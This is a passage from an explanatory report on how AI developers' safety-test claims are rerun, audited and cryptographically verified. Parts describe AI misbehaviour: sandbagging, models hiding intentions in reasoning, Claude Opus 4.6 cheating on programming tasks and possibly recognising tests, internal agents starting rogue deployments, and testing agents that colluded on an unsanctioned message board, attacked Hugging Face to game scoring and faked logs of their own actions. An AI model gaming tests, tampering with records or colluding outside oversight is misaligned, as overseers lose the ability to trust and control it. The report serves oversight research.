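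They sorted the results into 50,461 groups, each consisting of one model, one benchmark (or part of one) and one metric. For an ordinary test, they looked for only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of the answer. For an agent test, they also looked for the testing software, the plan and the limits. Even by this undemanding standard, 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one of these settings. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked the plan and the limits. Even a complete entry wouldn't guarantee an identical rerun, because the list leaves out the hardware and the random seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices.

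For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the collection had results from both the developer and someone else. Developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, compared with 16.6% for outsiders' entries. Companies may have published settings elsewhere that the collection didn't include, but anyone relying on this record alone can't rerun the developers' tests and would have little more success with most of the outsiders' tests.

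In the same study, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the 28 pieces of information the researchers wanted, including its purpose and known limitations. The researchers took much of this information from automatically written summaries of benchmarks, but had summaries for only 211 of the 635. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a summary scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%. The low median therefore seems to reflect missing summaries at least as much as missing documentation.

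Repetition is rare. For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark in the collection, only one party had reported a result, so readers have no second result to compare.

However, outsiders do run public safety benchmarks. Only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came from the developer alone, compared with 15.1% on agent benchmarks and 12.5% on general ones.

That doesn't mean outsiders have checked 99.2% of developers' safety claims, because many of the results come only from outsiders, with no developer's figure to check. The collection is also incomplete. It may omit private tests that appear only in a system card, which by definition only the developer has reported. The researchers had an AI model categorize each benchmark by its name and then checked the list by hand, so the boundaries of "safety" are rough.

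### How often scores disagree

When several parties report scores for the same model on the same benchmark, the scores diverge in 7.2% or 51.9% of cases, depending on how one counts. Reuel and colleagues call scores divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a 0-to-100 scale.

The lower figure covers every combination of model and benchmark with more than one reporter. There are about 900 of these (1.8% of 49,865), so 7.2% is about 65 combinations. The higher figure covers only groups in which at least two organisations gave scores on the same metric. Scores diverge in 94 of these 181 groups.

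Both figures can be right. A benchmark may have several metrics, so 65 combinations can contain 94 divergent groups. If only 181 groups allow a comparison, at least about 700 of the 900 combinations have no scores to compare, and the lower figure seems to count these as cases without divergence. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better measure of how often comparable scores disagree, though it is based on 181 groups out of more than 50,000.

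Even that figure probably overstates real conflict. The five-point threshold makes no allowance for chance. If two independent scores each had a standard error of three points, they would differ by more than five points about 24% of the time, even if the model and method were the same. The researchers' software can also match names wrongly. In checks of 200 examples each, it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. Their example of a large disagreement is Llama 3.2's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, which one organisation reported as 20.9% and another as 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

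Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a narrower and cleaner comparison. For one leading model from each of eight developers, it compared the published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, with the score from its own runs.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
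| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concludes that systematic exaggeration is rare. But with standard errors of two to three points, Epoch could detect an exaggeration only if a published score were at least roughly four to six points too high. Mistral published no score of its own, so Epoch used an outside score that Mistral had endorsed. Of the other seven scores, six are higher than Epoch's. The average difference is 1.1 points with a standard error of about 1.0, which is consistent with either chance or a slight upward bias.

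GPQA Diamond measures ability, and the result doesn't carry over easily to safety. The answers are multiple choice, which leaves little room for disagreement over grading. The developer also wants a high score, so it has good reason to elicit the model's best work, as an outside tester does, whereas on a test of dangerous ability a low score suits the developer. Epoch's comparison is still useful evidence that companies don't simply invent numbers. Together with the Evaluation Cards results, it suggests that many of the wider disagreements come from differences in set-up, though neither study tested that directly.

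### Judging a disagreement

Suppose the outside laboratory finally gets its materials and finds that the model refuses 480 of 500 requests, where the developer reported 495. To see whether chance could explain the gap, it can compare the two rates:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, 0.99 and 0.96, and p is the combined rate, 975 out of 1,000. The denominator is about 0.0099, so z is about 3.0. If the two runs had the same true refusal rate, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur only about 0.2% of the time. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few failures, gives about 0.4%, which still makes chance an unlikely cause.

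This formula assumes two independent samples. If the laboratory used the same 500 requests, it should compare them one by one and look only at those with different results:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of requests that failed only in the second run and c is the number that failed only in the first. If all five original failures happened again along with 15 new ones, b is 15, c is 0 and z is about 3.9. If the five original failures all became refusals and 20 others failed, z is 3.0. The laboratory can do this calculation only if the developer shares its raw records.

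The evidence is weaker when requests within a set resemble each other. If the laboratory wrote new requests, and both sets consisted of 50 ideas each worded ten ways, with the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, z would fall to about 1.3 and a gap of 15 refusals would be unremarkable.

A high z rules out chance as the explanation for the difference between the two scores, but little else. The laboratory can't use it to determine which score is right or whether anyone did anything wrong. An ordinary difference in settings can easily produce a high z. Anthropic's two scores for Fable 5.1, one through the API and one on claude.ai, differed by more than the three points in this example.

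The laboratory can narrow the cause by swapping graders. It marks the developer's stored answers with its own grader and asks the developer to mark the new answers. If the developer's answers also score 96% under the laboratory's grader, the models behaved alike and the marking rules differ. If they still score 99%, the laboratory can change one setting at a time, perhaps starting with the system prompt, until the gap closes. If the gap never closes, a changed model, a mistake or selective reporting becomes a more plausible explanation.

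A result that agrees with the developer's needs to be interpreted as carefully as one that disagrees. If the true refusal rate were 96%, a laboratory that could run only 50 requests would still see no failures about 13% of the time. It could then announce that it had confirmed the developer's figure, even though its test had little power to contradict that figure.

### Tests by rivals and governments

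In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. According to OpenAI (2025), both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models so that these wouldn't interfere with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those for four of its own models, including o3 and GPT-4o.

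The Claude models were as good as or slightly better than OpenAI's best at following a system prompt when a user tried to override it. They did less well against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training. In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. This reduced the number of false statements they made but also made them less useful, and the answers they did give were still often wrong.

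The jailbreak results show why outsiders need the models' answers as well as the scores. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 disguised forms, and an AI grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3. When staff read the answers, they decided that most of the apparent gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked how to turn away certain tenants without admitting the reason. Opus 4 suggested lawful ways to screen applicants, but the grader marked the reply as a failure. The grader made mistakes on every model, but more often on Claude, which tended to redirect requests that other models bluntly refused.

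The choice of questions could also favour one developer's models. For a test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had developed to trip up particular models, mainly its own. Claude's good results were unsurprising because nobody had searched for Claude's weak points. OpenAI warned that the comparisons weren't exact and that its deliberately difficult tests didn't show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

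Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic's half of the exercise found no serious misalignment in any of the models. It also reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse, such as making drugs, more readily than o3. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* instead groups o4-mini with o3, describing both as broadly in line with Anthropic's own models. Both summaries may be accurate if o4-mini did well overall but poorly on misuse. Anthropic also found some degree of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in every model except o3.

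This exchange was valuable, but each company used its own tests, so it was closer to replication than to a rerun of published results. It could reveal weaknesses that a model's developer had missed, and OpenAI said Anthropic's findings supported OpenAI's view that its reasoning models were more robust. It couldn't establish whether a particular number in either company's system card was correct. Because the two companies compete directly, each has a reason to look hard for faults in the other's models, and readers have a reason to check the comparisons.

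Government institutes can get access that most outsiders can't. On 5 May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may hand over versions with weakened safeguards or none, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

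That is a substantial amount of testing, but the count doesn't show how often the government's results matched the developers' own. The institutes also haven't always published enough for others to repeat their work. Staufer and colleagues scored the reports that the US and UK institutes issued in late 2024 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each averaged about 1.2 out of 2, well above the average of 0.86 for all 20 reports in the survey, which included many from developers. An earlier report from the UK institute had scored 0.67. The two later reports got full marks for explaining choices and stating limitations, but only half marks for describing procedures and access. They got none for explaining whether and how the developers had selected and paid the testers. Those reports are two years old, and newer ones may be better. Testing in classified settings will make it harder to publish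 reports in full.

### What a rerun can't settle

Repeating a test exactly also repeats any faults in its design. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's buffer-overflow test with Meta's own prompt, they got a similarly low score, and they exposed the test's weakness only by changing the method.

In OpenAI's jailbreak test, the Claude models sometimes resisted harmful requests translated into less common languages such as Guarani, apparently because they didn't understand them. Repeating the test would give the same reassuring score, but a later model that understood Guarani better might fail.

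Full disclosure doesn't fix a bad design either. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM rates how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. Reuel and colleagues worry that companies will present complete documentation as evidence of a good evaluation. Thorough reporting does let critics find a test's faults, which may be the best reason to demand it.

For the most dangerous subjects, developers can't safely disclose everything. A good test of whether a model can help to make a biological weapon may contain information useful to someone who wants to make one. Published questions are also more likely to leak into training data. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, proposes that companies publish the main findings and some example tasks from biological tests, share detailed methods only within trusted networks, and keep private datasets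 and specific weaknesses confidential. Under that scheme, much of what a laboratory needs to rerun a test exactly would not be public.

Developers can withhold more than the danger requires. Anthropic's Claude 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or difficult planning. They suggest that publishing one question, with the hazardous parts blacked out, would have given readers much more information without revealing the test.

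If a developer has to withhold details, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. The body could then judge whether the testers tried hard enough, and rerun the test if it had the model and the equipment. Other readers would have to trust its statement, so they would need to know what it examined and whether it ran any tests itself.

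## Auditing the developer's evidence

An auditor with access to a developer's private records can settle questions that a rerun leaves open, such as how many tests the company ran before it published one. There are no generally accepted criteria yet for auditing the most advanced AI models, but Brundage and colleagues propose a procedure that draws on audits in other industries. The hypothetical 99% refusal claim shows what each step would involve.

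### From claim to opinion

The auditor first has to establish what the company's claim covers, which could be only the 500 test requests or every harmful request that the public sends. Suppose they agree on a scope between these two, and the claim is that the model refuses about 99% of single harmful messages in English on the consumer app.

Auditors then write down what would support the claim. The criteria might be that the figure matches the raw records, that human readers agree with the grader, that the company disclosed every run of the test, and that it tested the version it sells. Brundage and colleagues recommend recording such criteria before anyone sees the results. They also want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they find something troubling, because a company can use a narrow scope to keep a promise in form only.

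Next, a contract sets out which systems, files and people the auditor may see. For the 99% claim, the auditor needs the test requests and the model's answers, every version of the grading instructions, a list of all the refusal tests the company ran, and a way to send the model new requests. If the company withholds something without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the company, as auditors in other fields do.

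The auditor can and should read all 500 answers, since a sample could easily miss a failure that the grader let through. Searching for unreported tests is harder. Suppose the company ran 200 evaluation jobs on the model, and five were refusal tests that it never disclosed. If the auditor opens n of N jobs at random, the chance that it misses all k hidden tests is

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 40 of the 200 jobs, that chance is 32%, and the auditor would have to open 90 to bring it below 5%. It would do better to search the computing logs for every job that used the refusal questions, though this works only if the logs are complete.

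Auditors rarely have time to rerun everything. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. If all five failures came from the 20 requests about biological weapons, the auditor would start by running each of those 20 several times.

Interviews help because documents often describe what a company meant to do rather than what it did. The auditor could ask the engineer who ran the test whether the grading rule changed after the first results came in. It could then put the same question to a colleague who hasn't seen the company's written answer.

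The company reads a draft before the auditor finalizes the report. It can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, but it shouldn't be able to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's objections and the auditor's replies, with arbitration if they still disagree. If the company explains that the five hidden runs used a broken prompt, the auditor should check whether anyone noticed the fault before seeing the scores.

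In a written opinion, the auditor might report that one named version of the model, with the consumer system prompt, refused 494 of 500 requests, one fewer than the grader counted, because the grader had missed a failure. The auditor would add that it found no undisclosed runs in the logs the company supplied, and that it didn't test long conversations or the API. The opinion would lapse if the company changed the model, the system prompt or the filters.

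That last condition is hard to apply, because experts haven't agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review. Brundage and colleagues suggest varying the schedule by subject, with a review of management once or twice a year, a new review at each release, and automatic monitoring of the model's everyday behaviour.

### Confirming the work or testing the conclusion

An auditor can do everything above without learning whether the test itself was good. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes *confirmation*, which checks the developer's own work, from *robustness*, which tests the same safety conclusion using methods an outsider chooses.

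An auditor can confirm a developer's evidence in several ways. It may reproduce a test, which the Forum calls replication. It may instead review the method, asking for example whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. This can reveal a badly designed test without running it, but will miss a bug that appears only when the test runs. A holistic review follows the reasoning from the results to the release decision. It can catch a company treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but it relies on documents, which may describe the intended system rather than the real one.

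Trying 500 new requests, as in the earlier replication example, would be a robustness test of the 99% claim. Even if the model did badly on it, an auditor hired only to confirm the company's figure could honestly approve it, and the company could then call the figure "independently audited".

The third use the Forum describes for outsiders is to supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks. A biosecurity firm that designs a test for a developer produces useful evidence, but it isn't checking anyone's claim. A system card that names several outside partners may therefore report little or no auditing. The Forum, whose members are developers, leaves them to decide when outside assessment is appropriate and how deep it should go.

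### How much the auditor can see

With *black-box* access, an auditor sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, much as a customer would. *White-box* access is complete, so the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), trace the internal activity behind an answer, and retrain the model. *Grey-box* access is partial, and definitions of it vary. It may include some internal activity, the probability of each possible next token, or the model's unedited written reasoning. Brundage and colleagues list token probabilities and unedited reasoning alongside black-box access, at their lowest level of assurance.

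These kinds of access can lead to different findings about refusals. Suppose two models refuse the same request at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. The first word of the refusal has a probability of 99.9% in one model and 55% in the other. A black-box tester sees two identical refusals. An auditor who can see the probabilities learns that the second model came close to starting its answer differently, so rewording the request slightly might get a harmful reply. With white-box access, the auditor could also train away the refusals and measure what the model can do without them.

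The case against relying on black-box access is that one successful attack proves a safeguard can fail, but a thousand failed attacks don't prove it works. The attacker may be weak, or the model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access at the end of 2025.

Full access to the model wouldn't be enough either. The weights contain no record of unpublished test results, so logs, internal documents and interviews matter more for checking the 99% claim.

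Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A thief who obtained the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Training methods are trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Privacy law restricts access to some data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some information.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on company premises or on monitored company computers, with only part of the team seeing the most sensitive material. Sealed test environments could protect the developer's sensitive material and also stop the developer from watching the auditor's tests and preparing the model for them. With such precautions, security is a weak reason to stop an auditor from reading 500 answers and a list of test runs on a company laptop, though it remains a strong reason not to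 let copies of the weights leave the building.

### Four levels of assurance

"Audited" can describe anything from a few weeks with an API to years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026 to make the difference clear. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see | What they could catch | What they could miss |
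|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need expert elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of logs; detailed safety documents; staff from several teams | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; failure to follow policies | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
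| 3: high | Years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; internal messages about safety; any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company, with surprise inspections and technical checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

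Each level depends on assumptions. At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, they gather most of their own evidence but assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. Level 3 still depends on the monitoring equipment working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Level 4 is for cases where even a determined cheat must fail, such as an arms-control-style agreement between the US and China.

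If the invented developer had hidden five of its six test sets, a level 1 auditor would probably have accepted its word that there was only one. A level 2 auditor would have had a reasonable chance of finding the others, which is a good practical reason to want level 2. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and level 1 as the minimum for other developers of advanced AI.

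They called level 1 the best practice at the time and expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but they thought that with significant investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

One of the first audits that Brundage and colleagues place at level 1 concerned *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on its own will contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated this risk as very low but not fully negligible for the company's deployed models. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it ten weeks later.

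METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) states that the reviewers received an unredacted draft of the risk report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team and samples of test data. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't taught the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. This matters because penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning without improving its behaviour.

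Anthropic first answered that this training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, so this is a good example of how follow-up questions can improve a developer's report even at a low level of assurance.

Other checks were more limited. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but by publication it had spoken to only one, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much additional effective computing power had gone into the newer model.

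METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model, Claude Opus 4, might pursue bad aims by a kind of instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this. METR considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. The numbers fell partly because Anthropic improved its report, so readers of the final documents see a better argument than METR first received.

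METR preserved more of that history in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the version it received on 11 February and the revision of 3 March. In the first, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR says it asked for more information on over two dozen points. It again accepted the overall conclusion, but with two major objections.

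The first objection was that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also listed misbehaviour that made it doubt how much the tests had caught, including cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of METR's own programming tasks. The second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them.

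Private correspondence also revealed a flaw in one of Anthropic's experiments that had probably led it to overstate the model's skill at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. METR became slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the other experiments. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones.

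METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An auditor deciding whether a model is ready for release won't have that evidence. Anthropic also could have vetoed publication of the review, although it used its editorial control only to have METR reword one minor point.

Both reviews started from a safety argument that Anthropic had written. In early 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a broader assessment of *rogue deployments*, in which AI agents run without the company's permission. METR had more direct access to private information and more editorial independence than in its previous work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly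 resistant to security measures. METR expected this resistance to increase substantially in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### Reviewing a method without repeating it

The outside review of gpt-oss provided a different kind of confirmation. Over several weeks, OpenAI showed reviewers records of its test runs and explained how it had trained the deliberately dangerous version of the model. OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response to the reviewers' recommendations. It published the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others.

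A rerun might have reproduced the original weaknesses, so advice on the method was probably more useful in this case. But the reviewers didn't retrain the model themselves. If a coding error by OpenAI had left the dangerous version weaker than it should have been, the reviewers could have caught it only if it showed up in the records.

Contract terms also affect what the public learns from such work. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI has published, even an unreleased model's outputs are confidential. OpenAI says it checks testers' publications for confidentiality and accuracy before approving them. An outside tester's silence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it found nothing.

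### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. The three visitors worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits.

They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, rather than to steal the answers.

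The investigation shows why it matters who picks the records. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check that set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one back to its author. This was a sensible check because rereading the supplied transcripts would not have shown whether any were missing. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

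In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had also successfully faked part of the record of their own actions. The cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out better-hidden tampering. Like financial auditors, AI auditors have to consider that a company may have falsified its records, but they also have to consider that the system under examination may have altered the logs without the company's knowledge.

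Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and people alone could not have covered the material in the time available. The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free API credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The reading agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR did not notice them lying but wasn't confident that it would have caught them if they had.

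OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't test how it would have acted in other circumstances. The agreement limited them to seven questions and excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR has said a full investigation should also trace such behaviour to its causes in training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

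OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The report is good evidence of what the agents did over several days in July, but it is not an audit of OpenAI's safety practices, and METR didn't present it as one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model just before release could not have caught the incident, because the incident arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.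 Apollo has an interest in the outcome because it has been preparing to do this work itself, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Anthropic began such an arrangement in autumn 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic treats the secrecy objection as a reason for outside access. Because it can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors, it wants outsiders to examine that information and report their conclusions.

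The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). This is a clear improvement on the terms of the Opus 4.6 review. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), so readers will need to know what kind of material it has them remove.

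On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the investigations. But he argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. He hopes this first phase will lead to the stronger version Altman pledged.

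Employee-like access goes well beyond what level 1 requires, but whether the resulting audits reach level 2 or higher will depend on what the evaluators check for themselves. Evaluators with this access can still just summarise what the staff say. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told reporters that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

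### Why a favourable audit doesn't show that a model is safe

Suppose an auditor with excellent access confirms that the invented model refuses about 99% of single harmful messages on the consumer app. A reader could still be wrong to call the model safe, and more wrong to call the company safe. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error*, in which a reader treats a correct finding about one part as if it applied to the whole.

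A system can be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A user might split a dangerous project into 20 harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations, and the model could answer every one without lowering its refusal rate. The model might also refuse a task in a chat window but carry it out when another company builds it into an agent with access to tools. Conversely, strong outside controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies.

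The product can also change during or after the audit. A developer might connect the same model to a new search tool, relax a filter, or send some users' requests to a cheaper model. The audited figure would still be accurate for the old setup, which people may no longer be using.

A model's refusal rate can become irrelevant if its weights are stolen, because the thief could remove the refusals through further training. A company may protect its public service well but store the weights carelessly. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have already had intellectual property related to AI research stolen.

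Finally, the company may have riskier systems than the one it offered for audit, such as internal agents with broad permissions or versions made for particular customers. In July 2026, an auditor could have confirmed every refusal score for OpenAI's public products without examining the research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

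## Technical proof that a reported test was run

An auditor who checks a score against a developer's files still has to trust that the files are genuine. Researchers are developing methods to reduce that dependence, which could let a developer prove that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model's weights or, in some cases, the test questions.

### Committing to the model and the plan

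A developer can begin by fixing the details of a test before running it. It puts each file through a *hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. By publishing the string, the developer commits itself to the file without revealing it:

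commitment = H(file, r)

Here r is a long random number that the developer keeps secret until it reveals the file. Without r, an outsider could guess the contents of a short file, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

For the invented refusal test, the developer would commit to the model's weights and to a plan containing the 500 requests, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the grading rule. After the test, it would show the plan to an auditor, who would recompute its hash. If the hashes match, nobody rewrote the plan after seeing the results.

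However, the commitment doesn't prove that the committed model produced the score. The developer could commit to one model and test another, or invent the 495 refusals.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues used such proofs to link a model to its test results.

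Their software converts the model's calculations into a long list of equations. For each test question, the developer feeds in the question x, the model's answer y and the secret weights W. The proof establishes that

y = f(x, W), and W has the published hash H(W)

where f is the model's architecture, the sequence of calculations it performs. A developer that invented an answer could not, in practice, produce a valid proof for it.

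The person checking the proof learns the hash, the general architecture and whatever answers the developer chooses to include. If the developer publishes every answer with its proof, readers can calculate the score themselves and look for other problems. The developer can instead make another proof that combines the results and reveals only the score, but then someone has to check the scoring code. If an AI model graded the answers, the developer would also have to prove the grader's calculations.

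Checking a proof is quick, but making one is slow. South and colleagues measured these costs for a single proof:

| Model | Parameters | Operations | Time to prove | Time to check | Proving key |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple image classifier (MLP) | 3,600 | 3,500 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s | 14 MB |
| Small image classifier (CNN) | 19,800 | 68,600 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| Sequence model (LSTM) | 29,000 | 950,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
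| Tiny language model (nanoGPT) | 250,000 | 51.4 million | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |
| Image generator (VAE decoder) | 1,065,000 | 12.6 million | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |

The computing resources needed to generate a proof depend more on the model's number of operations than on its number of parameters, which is why nanoGPT required more than the larger image generator. The biggest obstacle was the proving key, a file the developer must hold in memory.

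Each token a language model writes also requires a separate proof. The proofs for 500 nanoGPT answers of 100 tokens each would take about 4.4 years on one machine, though the developer could divide the work among many machines.

Later systems are much faster. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites one called zkLLM, which took under 15 minutes to make a proof of about 200 kilobytes for a model with 13 billion parameters, 52,000 times as many as nanoGPT. If one such proof covered a whole answer, proving 500 answers would take about five days on one system. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes ZK-DeepSeek, a large language model whose proofs have a constant size.

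*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to proving a benchmark result. Its method shows that committed weights reach a claimed value on a declared set of test sequences, and readers can check this without the developer's computing power. But that value comes directly from the model's calculations, while a refusal test also requires the model to write answers and a grader to judge them.

Gong and colleagues warn that a valid proof shows that an answer is consistent with the committed weights, but not how much computing was used to produce it. This matters to customers paying for a large model, but less for a refusal rate, which describes how the committed model behaves however much computing it uses.

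Zero-knowledge proofs can hide test questions from the public but not from the developer, which has to run the model on them. An outside body that wants to keep its questions secret from the developer needs another method.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A *secure enclave*, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer. The computer's processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The processor also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign hashes of the software running in the enclave. Anyone can check these signed hashes, called an *attestation*, against the manufacturer's certificates.

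Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol with three steps:

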